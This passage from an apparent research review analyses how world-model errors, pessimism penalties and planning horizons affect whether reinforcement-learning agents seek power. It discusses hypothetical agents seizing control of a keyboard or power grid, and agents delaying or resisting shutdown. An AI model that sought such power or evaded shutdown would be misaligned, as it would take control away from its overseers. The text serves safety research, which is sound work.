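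| Planner | All ten options worth 0.5: goes to the hub / gets on average | One option worth 0.8: goes to the hub / gets on average |
|---|---|---|
| Exact estimates | never / 0.60 | always / 0.80 |
| Takes estimates at face value | 98% / 0.50 | nearly always / 0.68 |
| Subtracts 0.2 | never / 0.60 | 50% / 0.70 |
| Subtracts 0.3 | never / 0.60 | 33% / 0.67 |

Pessimism stops the planner from wrongly preferring the hub with ten ordinary options. When one option really is good, the most cautious planner gets almost as much as the planner that takes its estimates at face value, because the latter picks a wrong option about 40% of the time. The planner with the smaller penalty does at least as well in both cases. The loss from pessimism is large only relative to what a planner with an accurate model would get.

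Some of that loss comes from the data and would affect any planner. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a good planner, MOReL's loss depends on how soon the best policy would reach something unknown. If the policy would take 20 steps to get there, as with the hall behind the lock, the loss at γ = 0.9 is at most 12% of the difference between the best and worst conceivable returns. They also prove that in the worst case no other method could do much better with the same data.

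Experiments show that a planner with a penalty can still go beyond the behavior in its data. Yu and colleagues trained MOPO, which uses such a penalty, on recordings of a simulated cheetah learning to run, but rewarded jumping. MOPO scored 4,017, while the best recorded episode scored 1,809. In a similar test, a simulated ant had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO scored 2,531 with the penalty and 14 without it, so in this case the penalty helped the agent use an option outside its data.

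MOPO can also fail to learn good behaviour that its data contains. On recordings of a hopping robot, half of them from a fully trained policy, it scored 24 on a scale where 100 is expert level. A policy trained only to imitate the recordings scored 112, and MOPO without its penalty scored 56. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert level when the dataset includes expert behaviour.

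### Is pessimism a safeguard or a disguise?

An agent might avoid a powerful position only because its model's predictions about what would happen there are uncertain. This caution could be a real safeguard, or it could hide a tendency to seek power that reappears when the model improves.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes the strongest case for a safeguard. Its idealised agent assigns a probability to each of many possible world models. The agent selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, and follows the plan whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest. It can also leave a decision to a mentor, who may be human.

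They prove that if β is high enough, the agent will probably never cause an event that has never happened before, such as taking control of a power grid. For any such event, one possible model matches the real world until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until the event happens, no observation can count against this model. If the agent keeps the model under consideration, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent does something else. If every action has a worst-case value of zero, it defers to the mentor.

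Cohen and Hutter also apply the idea informally to an agent whose reward is a number that an operator types on a keyboard. Such an agent might gain by seizing the keyboard, and keeping it could require control over all existing infrastructure. A pessimistic agent would also consider a model in which the reward reflects the operators' satisfaction. A takeover is worth little in that model, so the takeover's worst-case value is low. Cohen and Hutter present this as a plausible motivation for pessimism, not as a settled result.

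The proof requires extreme pessimism. The chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the probability the agent initially gives to the model in which the event ends all reward. If w is one in a thousand, β has to be 0.99999 for this limit to be 1%. At β = 0.95 the limit is 50, which guarantees nothing. The agent also takes far too much computation unless its set of models is very simple. The protection against an event ends once the mentor has caused it. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2003 study by Gaskett, which found that extreme worst-case planning did more harm than good.

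MOPO is designed to be pessimistic only while its model is uncertain. Yu and colleagues show that the method finds the optimal policy when the uncertainty is zero, and Turner and colleagues prove that for most goals, optimal policies tend to keep options open. In the example of the hub with one good option, suppose the penalty always equals the largest possible error. With the same goal throughout, the planner goes to the hub one time in three when both are 0.3, half the time when both are 0.2, and always when both are 0.1 or less.

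A set of learned models can also come to agree about a powerful position that no agent has occupied, because they generalise from similar states. The penalty then disappears, though the prediction is untested. This can't happen to Cohen and Hutter's agent if β is high enough, because only the event itself could rule out the model that predicts disaster. For the methods researchers use, concealment is therefore the better description, although temporary caution is still useful while the model is wrong.

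### Would a pessimistic agent accept shutdown?

An agent's records usually stop when someone switches it off, so shutdown may be as unfamiliar to it as a position of great power. Pessimism that steers the agent away from power may therefore also make it unwilling to be switched off, which would make that pessimism less reassuring.

Suppose an agent can carry on as usual for a reward of 0.6 per step, gain power for a predicted 0.9 per step, or accept shutdown and get nothing. At γ = 0.9, these options are worth 6, 9 and 0. If MOPO penalises the powerful position by more than 0.3 per step, the agent prefers to carry on as usual. It prefers shutdown to power only if the penalty exceeds 0.9. A moderate penalty therefore leads the agent to carry on as usual rather than accept shutdown.

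The case is harder when the agent's operators are about to switch it off and it could stop them only by doing something unfamiliar. In MOReL, resisting leads to HALT, an absorbing state with negative rewards. If the data contains enough examples of shutdown, accepting it has a value of zero, so the agent accepts. If it doesn't, both choices lead to HALT and the agent has no reason to prefer either. When the absorbing state gives zero reward, as in the 2026 method, the two choices have equal value even if the data contains enough examples of shutdown.

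Cohen and Hutter don't discuss shutdown, but their argument extends to it. If nobody has ever switched an agent off, cooperating with shutdown and disabling the off switch would both be unprecedented. Both have a worst-case value of zero, so if these are the agent's only options, it defers to the mentor. But if the agent knows a familiar way to delay shutdown, such as asking for more time to finish a task, the theorem does not rule out its doing so.

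## What changes when the planner looks less far ahead?

Like pessimism, making the planner count fewer future steps can limit the damage from a poor model. It gives options less weight, because their benefits usually come late. Engineers can also shorten planning by cutting simulated experience short and using an estimate for everything after the cut. This can instead draw an agent toward unfamiliar states, though not necessarily toward states with many options.

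### Why a shorter horizon can help

Suppose designers judge an agent by its reward over a horizon of 100 steps (γ = 0.99), but the agent learned its model from very little data. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) showed that the agent can earn more of that reward if it plans with a smaller γ.

They explain this as overfitting. When γ is 0, only the next reward counts, so the dynamics don't matter and, barring ties, only one policy can be optimal. As γ rises, more policies become optimal under some possible dynamics. With ten states and two actions, there are 1,024 policies that always take the same action in the same state, and at least 256 of them can be optimal when γ is close enough to 1. A longer horizon therefore increases the number of policies that errors in the model could lead the planner to choose.

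Jiang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the reward the agent loses. This limit is the sum of two terms. The first is the difference between the two horizons times the highest possible reward per step. If that reward is 1, planning over 10 steps instead of 100 adds 90 to the limit. The second term comes from the model's errors, and it grows at least as fast as the square of the planning horizon but shrinks as data accumulates. The limit is therefore usually lowest at some intermediate horizon, which lengthens with more data.

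They tested this on 1,000 random environments with ten states and two actions, using datasets of 5 to 50 short trajectories of random actions. The best γ for planning rose with the amount of data but averaged less than 0.65 even for the largest datasets, a horizon of under three steps. These environments had rewards everywhere, so a short-sighted planner missed little. The hall behind the twenty-step lock would be much harder for such a planner.

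### Options pay off late

The robot in the building goes right, toward the ten rooms, for 91% of random goals when it looks very far ahead. This falls to 78% with a horizon of two steps (γ = 0.5) and to 50% with a horizon of one step. The fall is small at first because the rooms are only one step beyond the hall. A horizon makes the planner overlook options only if it is short compared with the time they take to yield a reward.

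The performance lost by looking less far ahead also depends on how much the agent's actions matter. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, give an upper limit on this loss, and the limit grows with how much an action can change the probabilities of the next state. If actions don't change those probabilities, planning only one step ahead loses no performance.

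But this measure does not count options. It reaches its maximum with two doors that always lead to different rooms, so having ten doors can't raise it further. It also matters less over long horizons, because small influences add up. If the designers' horizon is 100 steps, the limit reaches half its maximum when the choice of action shifts only 1% of the probability, other things being equal. The result suggests that short horizons do harm wherever an agent has some lasting control, but not that they do the most harm in states with many options.

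### When a model ranks plans in the wrong order

A shorter horizon also limits how badly a model can mislead a planner. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty et al., 2026) defines a learned model as exploitable if some policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality.

The hub with ten options can produce reversals in both directions. A model that overestimates ordinary options can wrongly rank going to the hub above staying in the safe state, and a model that leaves out a good option can wrongly rank staying above going. Both count as exploitation, so we can't infer from a proof that a model is exploitable whether its errors overstate or understate the value of options. Under this definition, a model can also be exploitable without the planner choosing the worse policy.

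Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that if the planner can adjust its policy by small amounts, such as going left 31% of the time instead of 30%, a model that gets any ranking wrong is exploitable, unless it gives every policy the same value. At any policy, one direction of adjustment raises the policy's value fastest in the model, and one raises it fastest in reality. If these directions differ, some small adjustment makes the policy better in the model and worse in reality, which gives a reversed pair. If they agree at every policy, the model ranks all policies correctly.

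This remains true if the planner considers only nearly optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones. It isn't necessarily true if the planner chooses from a short list of fixed policies, and the researchers don't settle when exploitation can be avoided in that case.

### The safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore ask when the model and reality can disagree about two policies by more than a tolerance ε in each direction. For rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that this can't happen if the planning horizon is no longer than

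H(ε, δ) = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

Here δ is the model's largest error for any state and action, measured as the share of probability it puts on the wrong next states. If we tolerate a reversal of 1, the largest reward an agent can get in one step, the formula simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is then 11 steps for an error of 0.01 and about 33 steps for an error of 0.001. Looking ten times further ahead requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

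Any longer horizon would be unsafe in some environments. Suppose one action keeps the agent in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, while another carries a 1% risk at each step of ending all reward, and the model confuses the two. At a horizon of 11 steps, the policies are worth 11 and 10, so the reversal is exactly 1. At 100 steps, they are worth 100 and about 50.

Suppose an agent can either get a reward of 0.6 per step immediately or take a detour that gives no reward for ten steps and then leads to a hall whose best room gives 0.9 per step forever. The delay multiplies the value of the room by γ¹⁰, so the detour is better only if 0.9 × γ¹⁰ is more than 0.6. This requires a γ above about 0.96, which corresponds to a horizon of about 25 steps. A planner limited to its safe horizon declines the detour when the model's error is 0.01 and takes it when the error is 0.001. The reward function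 is the same in both cases, but the planner's preference for the detour appears only when the model is accurate enough to allow a longer horizon.

We can repeat the calculation for random goals, where each room's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If the hall has ten rooms, the detour is better than a single room available immediately for a fraction γ¹⁰ × 10/11 of goals.

| Largest model error | Safe horizon | Value of the detour per step, compared with 0.6 | Random goals that favour the detour |
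|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 steps | 0.35 | 35% |
| 0.001 | 33 steps | 0.66 | 67% |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps | 0.81 | 82% |
| 0 | no limit | 0.90 | 91% |

With the least accurate model, the hall is the better choice for only about a third of goals, even though it has ten times as many rooms. The planner that declines it chooses correctly for its own horizon, because staying really is worth more over 11 steps. The theorem guarantees only that the model and reality roughly agree at the planner's horizon, so the planner's choice may still be poor at the designers' horizon.

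### One badly modelled state can limit the whole plan

The formula uses the largest error anywhere, so a single state can determine the safe horizon. In the earlier example of the operator who favoured one door, the typical error of 1.3 percentage points for that door would allow a horizon of 9.8 steps, but the 12-point error for each neglected door allows only 3.9. If the model assigns probability 1 to the wrong room for any door, its error there is 1 and the safe horizon is two steps, however accurate the model is elsewhere.

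If models are least accurate in option-rich states, the errors there shorten the safe horizon everywhere. Designers can't calculate the largest error without knowing the real dynamics, but they can try several horizons and keep the one that works best on data they have set aside. When Jiang and colleagues did this, the results were close to those of the best fixed horizon at every dataset size. With this method, designers would tend to choose longer horizons as their data grows, which would give late payoffs more weight.

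A planner can also shorten its horizon only where the model is poor. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to predict how much model error it would accumulate from each state. The agent combined forecasts of different lengths, giving less weight to those with more predicted error. They tested it in a four-room maze, using a model that was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. It learned faster than an agent without a model, while a version with a fixed horizon failed to learn.

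If the fourth room had the most options, this agent would simulate the fewest steps where they mattered most. But it might still account for what came later, because it adds a learned estimate of future reward at the end of each forecast. Whether it overlooked the options would depend on that estimate.

### Late costs disappear too

A short horizon can make an agent less cautious. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) describes a chain of states where a greedy action gives a reward of 1 per step and a patient action gives none. If the agent is ever greedy, it receives a large penalty at the end. With eleven choices and a penalty of 20, always being greedy yields 11 before the penalty and −9 in total, while always being patient yields 0. A planner whose horizon ends before the penalty chooses the greedy action.

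The same could happen with power. If an agent gains quickly by seizing resources and its operators respond much later, a planner with a short horizon would count the gain but not the response. So a short horizon discourages plans that build up options for later, but it can encourage plans that take something now and lose options as a result.

Nidadala and Guthi also show that more data doesn't always solve the problem. In another of their examples, the agent's first choice determines a reward at the end, but training uses only short segments from the middle of each record. These segments are identical whichever choice the agent made, so no number of them is enough to learn which choice was better.

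### States at the edge of reach

The planners discussed so far ignore or discount whatever lies beyond their horizon. Many agents that learn from a fixed dataset instead use a value estimate to account for everything after the last simulated step. They start from a recorded state, simulate a few steps in the world model (a rollout) and use the results to train the estimate. As in Q-learning, they update the estimate for each state using the estimate for the next one. Engineers keep the rollouts short to stop errors from accumulating.

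*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a flaw in this method. Suppose rollouts last five steps. Some states may be reachable from the recorded states in five steps but never in fewer. These edge-of-reach states can appear only at the end of a rollout, so the agent never simulates an action from them and never corrects their estimated values. It still uses those values to train its estimates for earlier states. Some of the values will be too high by chance, and maximisation bias makes the agent favour them.

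To separate this problem from model error, Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the true simulator and changed nothing else. They tested MOBILE, a leading method that penalises uncertainty, on three simulated robots. With the true simulator there is no uncertainty to penalise, so MOPO, MOReL and similar methods would all become the same procedure. The table shows each robot's average score over three datasets, on a scale where 100 is expert level. The last column gives scores for RAVL, a method designed to correct the problem.

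| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true simulator | RAVL, true simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 97.0 |

With a perfect model, the existing method collapsed on Walker2d and did much worse on Hopper, but largely kept its performance on HalfCheetah. In a related test with a learned model and no penalty, estimated values on Walker2d rose above 10 billion. At γ = 0.99, values that high would require rewards of about 100 million per step, but the rewards in the agent's rollouts averaged about 4, the same as in the real environment. False rewards in the model therefore can't explain the overestimates.

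Sims and colleagues then built a simpler test in which an agent moves around a flat plane. The model was again perfect, and rollouts lasted 10 steps instead of the full 30. The agent improved at first, then began aiming for places where it had no experience. By the end of training, it ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. When they supplied the correct values for edge-of-reach states, which made up only 0.4% of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

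### The edge need not have many options

Edge-of-reach states are defined by their distance from the data, though an agent that seeks them out may look as if it is seeking power. Suppose the records of the twenty-step lock end after the fifteenth correct press, and rollouts last five steps. The hall is then at the edge of reach. If the lock opened onto a cupboard with no other exit, the cupboard would be at the edge too. A hub that appears often in the records would not be, however many options it had. In the test on the plane, the agent could make the same moves everywhere, so the state it chose offered no more options than any other.

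Maximisation bias could still make an edge-of-reach state with many options more attractive if the agent has a separate, untrained estimate for each option. The experiments can't test this because each robot has the same set of possible actions in every state.

These results complicate the idea that better models simply reveal an agent's preferences. Uncertainty penalties tend to be larger far from the data, where edge-of-reach states usually are. Sims and colleagues conclude that existing methods work partly because these penalties happen to discourage agents from going there. As the model improves, the penalties shrink and the false attraction to those states can return. RAVL instead trains several value estimates and uses the lowest, because the estimates differ most for states the agent hasn't learned to value. This is also pessimistic, so it could hide real options at the edge along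 with imaginary ones.

### Longer rollouts

Later work has tried to reduce the problem by simulating further ahead. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) explains that short rollouts rely too much on biased value estimates, but long ones accumulate model errors.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman et al., 2025) presents NEUBAY, a method that continues each rollout until the model's uncertainty passes a threshold. It uses 100 models and no penalty for uncertainty. Rollouts often lasted between 64 and 512 steps. At γ = 0.99, discounting reduces the value estimate at the end of a rollout to 95% of its full size after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and less than 1% after 512, so an error in that estimate does much less harm when the rollout is long.

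On twelve datasets of simulated robots, NEUBAY averaged 80.1 when the threshold was the highest uncertainty found in the data. When the threshold was low enough to exclude the most uncertain tenth of the data, rollouts were shorter and the average fell to 22.5. In the worst cases, the agents greatly overestimated future rewards, as in Sims and colleagues' experiments.

Long rollouts without a penalty for uncertainty also remove two of the things that can hide options whose rewards come late, the short horizon and the penalty. But NEUBAY did poorly at steering a simulated ant through mazes, averaging 28.8, compared with 64.9 for the best other model-based method. The researchers attribute this to narrow data, physical contact that is hard to model, and rare rewards. Of their tasks, the mazes are most like the robot's building, because a wrong turn can lead to a dead end and the reward comes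 only at the goal.

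## Does more experience correct the errors?

Experience corrects overestimates of a state's value much more reliably than underestimates. An agent visits the states it overrates and discovers its mistake, but it avoids the states it underrates and so gets no evidence against its low estimates. If the agent keeps learning as it acts, it therefore tends to stop seeking options that its model wrongly predicts, but it may not find real options that the model omits. If it learns only from a fixed dataset, both kinds of error remain.

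### Why low estimates last longer

*The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter on this asymmetry, illustrates it with restaurants. People who eat at a good restaurant on a bad evening may never return to learn how good it usually is, whereas those who eat at a bad restaurant on a good evening will go back and probably be disappointed.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that any process that repeats what has worked becomes biased against alternatives that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against risky and novel alternatives. An option-rich state is novel to an agent if it rarely appears in the agent's data.

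*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that this bias appears even if a learner only tries a poor-looking option less often, rather than avoiding it completely. Suppose a door gives a random reward each time, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Many agents each try the door twice. An agent whose average reward is positive then tries it ten more times, and any other agent tries it only once more. The agents' final averages have a mean of −0.14, and 59% of them are negative.

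This happens because a lucky start gets diluted more than an unlucky one. An agent whose first two tries average +1 can expect an average of 1/6 after ten more. An agent whose first two tries average −1 adds only one more, so it can expect an average of −2/3. For k first tries, h further tries after a good start and l after a bad one, the bias is

−σ√k(h − l) / (√(2π)(k + l)(k + h))

where σ is the standard deviation of the payments. If the agents gave up entirely after a bad start (l = 0), the bias in the example would grow from −0.14 to −0.24.

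Better statistical methods don't remove the asymmetry. Denrell also considers learners who start with the correct probabilities for how good an option might be and update them by Bayes' rule, which gives small samples less weight. Their estimates are right on average. But if they sample more when early results are good, and everything is normally distributed, more than half of them end up with an estimate below their starting average. Smith and Winkler's correction for noisy estimates is also Bayesian, so it would not stop most agents from ending up with low estimates.

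### Counting the disappointments

In the hub example, each of the ten options is worth 0.5, but the model's estimates of them range from 0.2 to 0.8. On average, 3.3 of those estimates exceed 0.6, the value of the safe state.

If trying an option reveals its true value, the agent tries the best-looking option, gets 0.5, and moves on to the next. The highest remaining estimate averages 0.75 at first, then 0.69, 0.64 and 0.58, so the agent typically leaves for the safe state after three or four tries. Each try yields 0.1 less than the safe state would, for a total loss of about 0.33.

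The average number of disappointments an agent would need before leaving a hub is proportional to the number of options there. It is 0.7 for a hub with two options and 33 for one with 100. False attractions therefore last longest at hubs with many options, unless the model can learn about several options from trying one.

In the hub with one option worth 0.8, the pessimistic planner that subtracts 0.3 from its estimate of every untried option stays in the safe state two times in three. When it stays, it gets 0.6 per step, exactly as its model predicted, so the result gives no reason to revise the model. It gets 0.2 less per step than it would from the good option, so after two steps it has lost more than the average total loss from the disappointments.

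| Planner's adjustment to untried options | Average disappointments if all ten are worth 0.5 | Chance of ever finding the option worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.1 | 5.0 | 100% |
| None | 3.3 | 83% |
| Subtracts 0.1 | 1.7 | 67% |
| Subtracts 0.2 | 0 | 50% |
| Subtracts 0.3 | 0 | 33% |

The planner that takes its estimates at face value picks the good option about 60% of the time without learning and finds it 83% of the time with learning. In the remaining 17% of cases, the good option's estimate is below 0.6, so the planner never tries it.

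Denrell and March describe the same trade-off. People and organisations that learn slowly, imprecisely or forgetfully are more willing to try risky and new things, which protects them from rejecting good alternatives too early. However, they also stay longer with poor ones.

### Online and offline learning

An agent that learns online notices a lost option more easily than a new one. If the robot's operator bricks up a door in the hall, the robot will discover this the next time it tries to use the door. If the operator instead adds a door to the corridor, the robot's model still has a wall there, so none of its plans go through the new door, however long it spends planning.

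A common remedy is to add a bonus for actions the agent hasn't tried recently. The bonus grows with the square root of the number of steps since the last try. If it is 0.01 times that square root, the agent will retry an option that looks 0.1 worse than the safe state after 100 steps. Rechecking ten such options takes up about a tenth of the agent's time, and rechecking 100 takes up nearly all of it. Keeping the model accurate therefore takes the most time in the states with the most options.

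An agent that learns offline doesn't update its estimates when outcomes differ from its predictions, so it keeps returning to a hub it overrates and avoiding one it underrates.

Developers can record what a deployed agent does and retrain its model on the recordings. Even a little new data can help. Hansen and Wang's planner improved from 0.276 to 0.325 on unseen tasks after further training on 50 new trajectories per task. But if the recordings show only what the agent chose to do, retraining has the same asymmetry as online learning.

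### Retraining on failed plans

A simple way to repair a world model is to train it on what happened when the planner failed. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a planner that starts from random actions and repeatedly adjusts them to bring the predicted outcome closer to the goal. In a maze task, the more the planner refined a plan, the further the plan's real outcome fell short of the prediction. A slower planner, which samples many action sequences and searches around the best ones, had almost no such gap with the same model.

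The researchers ran the first planner's actions in a simulator, added the results to the training data and retrained the model. They call this online world modelling. They also tried adversarial world modelling, which needs no simulator. It slightly changes the recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to predict the original outcome. The table shows how often plans succeeded. The researchers didn't test online world modelling on Reacher, a task with a jointed arm.

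| Task | Original model | Online retraining | Adversarial retraining | Original model, sampling planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Get past a wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
| Reacher | 42% | – | 76% | 66% |

Online retraining helped on only one of three tasks and did not close the gap between predicted and real outcomes. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that poor coverage isn't necessarily the cause and point to abrupt changes in the predicted outcome as the actions change, which can trap the planner in plans that look good only in the model. Adversarial retraining smoothed these changes, but online retraining had little effect on them.

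The hub example suggests another possible reason. An agent with ten options runs out of overrated ones after trying a few, but a planner that can adjust every action by any amount has practically unlimited plans to choose from, so it may find another overrated plan each time the researchers correct one.

Adversarial retraining could also make the model miss options. It trains the model to predict the same result for slightly different actions, which is wrong if, for example, two neighbouring buttons open different doors. Agrawal and colleagues found that planning can get worse if the changes are too large, but they did not test whether retraining made the model miss options.

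Retraining on failures worked better in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026). The researchers trained a neural network to improve plans inside a fixed world model and used it to control a simulated robot arm that moves a cube. Some plans failed because the model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the gripper missed. The researchers recorded the planner's attempts, retrained the world model on them, and retrained the planner.

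The planner's score rose from 83.4 to 88.6 with one world model and from 66.6 to 84.8 with another, on a scale where 0 is no better than doing nothing and 100 is success every time. False grasps became much less common in the first model, but the planner could still exploit other errors, and Sommer and Schilling leave open when exploitation will recur. Their method may have worked better than online world modelling because one recurring error caused many of the failures, so correcting it improved many plans.

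Both methods collect data about plans that the model predicted would work. If the model wrongly predicts that one way of grasping the cube will fail, the planner would tend not to select it, so the new data would include that grasp only by accident.

### Asking which prediction is more realistic

Another repair needs no new recordings of the environment. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes showing people two predicted events and asking which is more physically realistic. The wording of the question matters because someone asked which event is better for the task might prefer a robot that walks through a wall, since it arrives sooner.

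The answers train the world model directly. If the model gives one event a probability of 0.2 and the other 0.6, the method puts the chance that a person will prefer the first at 25%, since 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. If the person prefers the first, training raises its probability relative to the other's.

Each comparison provides little information. A model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to learn as much as it could from 1,000 ordinary records. RENEW therefore starts with a trained model and concentrates the comparisons in states where several versions of the model disagree. In mazes of four sizes, 1,600 comparisons chosen this way raised the share of moves the model predicted correctly from 84–88% to 94–97%. The same number from randomly chosen states raised it to 90–93%. A program that knew the true rules judged the comparisons, so Bhamidipaty and colleagues have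 not yet shown that the method works with people's less reliable judgements.

RENEW selects queries by how uncertain the model is rather than by how good a plan looks, so it can correct an underrated option as easily as an overrated one. But the events it compares come from the model's own predictions. If the model gives almost no probability to a real way through a door, that outcome will rarely appear in a comparison. RENEW is also less likely to query a missing option if all versions of the model leave it out.

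### Agents that seek options or information

An agent that seeks options but never uses them, like the one waiting at the root of the branching tree, learns little about them. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training two policies together. One carries out skills, which are distinct patterns of behaviour, and the other looks for states where the agent's estimated empowerment is high. The estimate for a state is higher when the agent can carry out more skills from it with distinguishable results.

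In each training episode, the agent heads for a state with high estimated empowerment, then carries out a randomly chosen skill from there. Its data therefore includes the option-rich state and some of the futures it leads to. In one test, a simulated ant learned to go to the centre of an arena, from which its skills spread out in different directions. In another, a robot gripper moved close to some blocks and then knocked them about. When the researchers trained the policies for these two steps separately, the agent no longer reached the centre or the blocks reliably.

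They also tested the agent in a faster version of Crafter without any game rewards. After a billion training steps, it unlocked 7 to 8 of the 22 achievements per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier reward-free exploration method. It gathered materials, placed a crafting table and made tools. Early in training, it also built shelters from plants and tables. These option-rich states were rare when agents acted at random, so an agent that seeks options can make them much more common in its data.

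However, the researchers counted only changes to the agent's inventory as empowerment in this test, which steered the agent toward materials and tools. They also didn't train a world model on the resulting data, so we can only infer that a model would become more accurate in these states.

An agent that relies on a world model to find options needs data from a state to recognise that it offers many, but the agent may not visit the state until it recognises this. Ji and colleagues note that an earlier method, which estimates empowerment from a learned model, needs good coverage of action sequences in states with high empowerment. In the arena test, the ant using this method barely moved. The newer method has a milder version of the same problem because it can count only skills the agent has learned. An unfamiliar state with many options may therefore appear to have few until the agent has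 practised there.

Jung and colleagues reduced this problem by adding a bonus for uncertain predictions. Their empowerment-seeking agent settled into its final behaviour on the pendulum task after 3 episodes. R-MAX, which treats everything untried as good, took between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the states. R-MAX had to try almost every action in every part of the environment, while the empowerment-seeking agent explored only a small part of it. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeking options, because the two agents used different kinds of model and R-MAX also had to learn the reward.

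An agent that seeks empowerment can also miss gateways, places that give access to new options, if they are beyond its planning horizon. Jung and colleagues show this with a simulated taxi that looks three steps ahead. A waiting passenger raises the taxi's empowerment only if the taxi is at most two steps away. At the twenty-step lock, an agent with the same horizon would not detect the ten rooms beyond it until it had pressed the right button 18 times.

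A curious agent can collect data about options without recognising them as options. It can learn where a corridor's only door leads in one trip, but it needs at least ten trips to learn where a hall's ten doors lead, so it spends more time where there are more options to learn about. It also investigates options that look bad as readily as those that look good, so it can correct both kinds of error. But it still has to reach the hall first, and in Crafter the curious agent Plan2Explore almost never got as far as making a stone tool.

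### Gains that happen only once

Experience can correct a mistake only if the agent gets another chance. In the original building, where every room locks, the robot learns what a room is worth by entering it, and then it can't leave. Suppose the ten ordinary options at the hub lock in the same way. After its first disappointment, the agent loses 0.1 at every step, a discounted total of 1 at γ = 0.9. At a hub it can leave, the total loss from all its disappointments is 0.33.

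Simulated agents can learn about irreversible events because researchers restart the simulation. Ji and colleagues point out that a dead agent controls nothing and so has no empowerment, and their Crafter agent learned to avoid and fight enemies over many games. Jung and colleagues treat a fallen bicycle as a permanent state with zero empowerment. Their agent kept the bicycle upright from many starting positions, but they gave it the true dynamics in advance. They tested learning the dynamics only on the pendulum, where no mistake is permanent.

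Outside simulations, some ways of gaining power are also irreversible, and others may be possible only once. An agent that takes control of a power grid cannot start over if the operators respond in a way its model didn't predict. Even if the agent survives the attempt, it may learn little from it. Suppose its model gives a plan a 90% chance of success when the true chance is 50%. Half the time, the plan will succeed and the agent will see no sign that its model was wrong.

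Human judgement may not make up for missing data. Bhamidipaty and colleagues suggest comparisons by people partly because some data is too dangerous or difficult to collect, such as records of near-accidents on the road or rare economic events. But their method relies on people recognising obvious physical mistakes, such as objects passing through walls. People have much less reliable intuitions about how governments or rival companies would respond to an unprecedented seizure of power.

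For such events, learning online gives an agent little advantage over learning offline. It discovers that it has overrated the gain only after acting, and may never discover that it has underrated it. Before the event, it can learn only from smaller, simulated or historical cases, so the accuracy of its model depends on how closely those cases resemble the real one.

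## Does the answer differ for models trained on human text?

The answer is partly different for models trained on human text. A robot can learn about a state that offers many options only from records that include it, but a language model can learn about presidents, generals and large companies from text, without acting from their positions. Language models tend to be more accurate about well-known subjects than obscure ones. However, tests from 2025 and 2026 show that these models often predict the results of actions poorly, and none of the tests compares powerful positions with weak ones.

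### Predicting the next state in words

A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Much of that text describes actions and their results, such as turning a key and opening a door. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) suggests that a model may therefore learn how actions change the world without being trained to. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) defines a text world model as one that predicts a written description of the next state, which a planner can use to compare actions.

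In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models predict the response to an agent's action in five text environments. They gave each model the history of an episode and the agent's next action, and counted a prediction as correct only if it exactly matched the real response. The table compares Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the models they tested without examples, with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model they trained on records from each environment.

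| Environment | Claude, no examples | Claude, three examples | Small model, trained on records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 65% | 77% | 99.9% |
| Science experiments | 57% | 73% | 99% |
| Text adventures | 18% | 49% | 71% |
| Online shop | 59% | 57% | 79% |
| Calls to software tools | 0% | 0% | 49% |

Exact matching counts a correct prediction as wrong if it is worded differently. But on a looser score for tool calls, based on shared words, Claude still got only 11 out of 100 without examples, while the trained model got 79. A model therefore learns something about the results of actions from general text, but much more from records from the environment itself.

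The trained model needed more episodes in more open-ended environments. Its accuracy levelled off after about 20,000 episodes in the first three environments and about 70,000 in the shop, but was still rising at 160,000 for tool calls. The researchers attribute this partly to the many ways of combining calls. That fits the earlier argument that many possible combinations of tools leave little data on each, but the wording of the responses also varied more.

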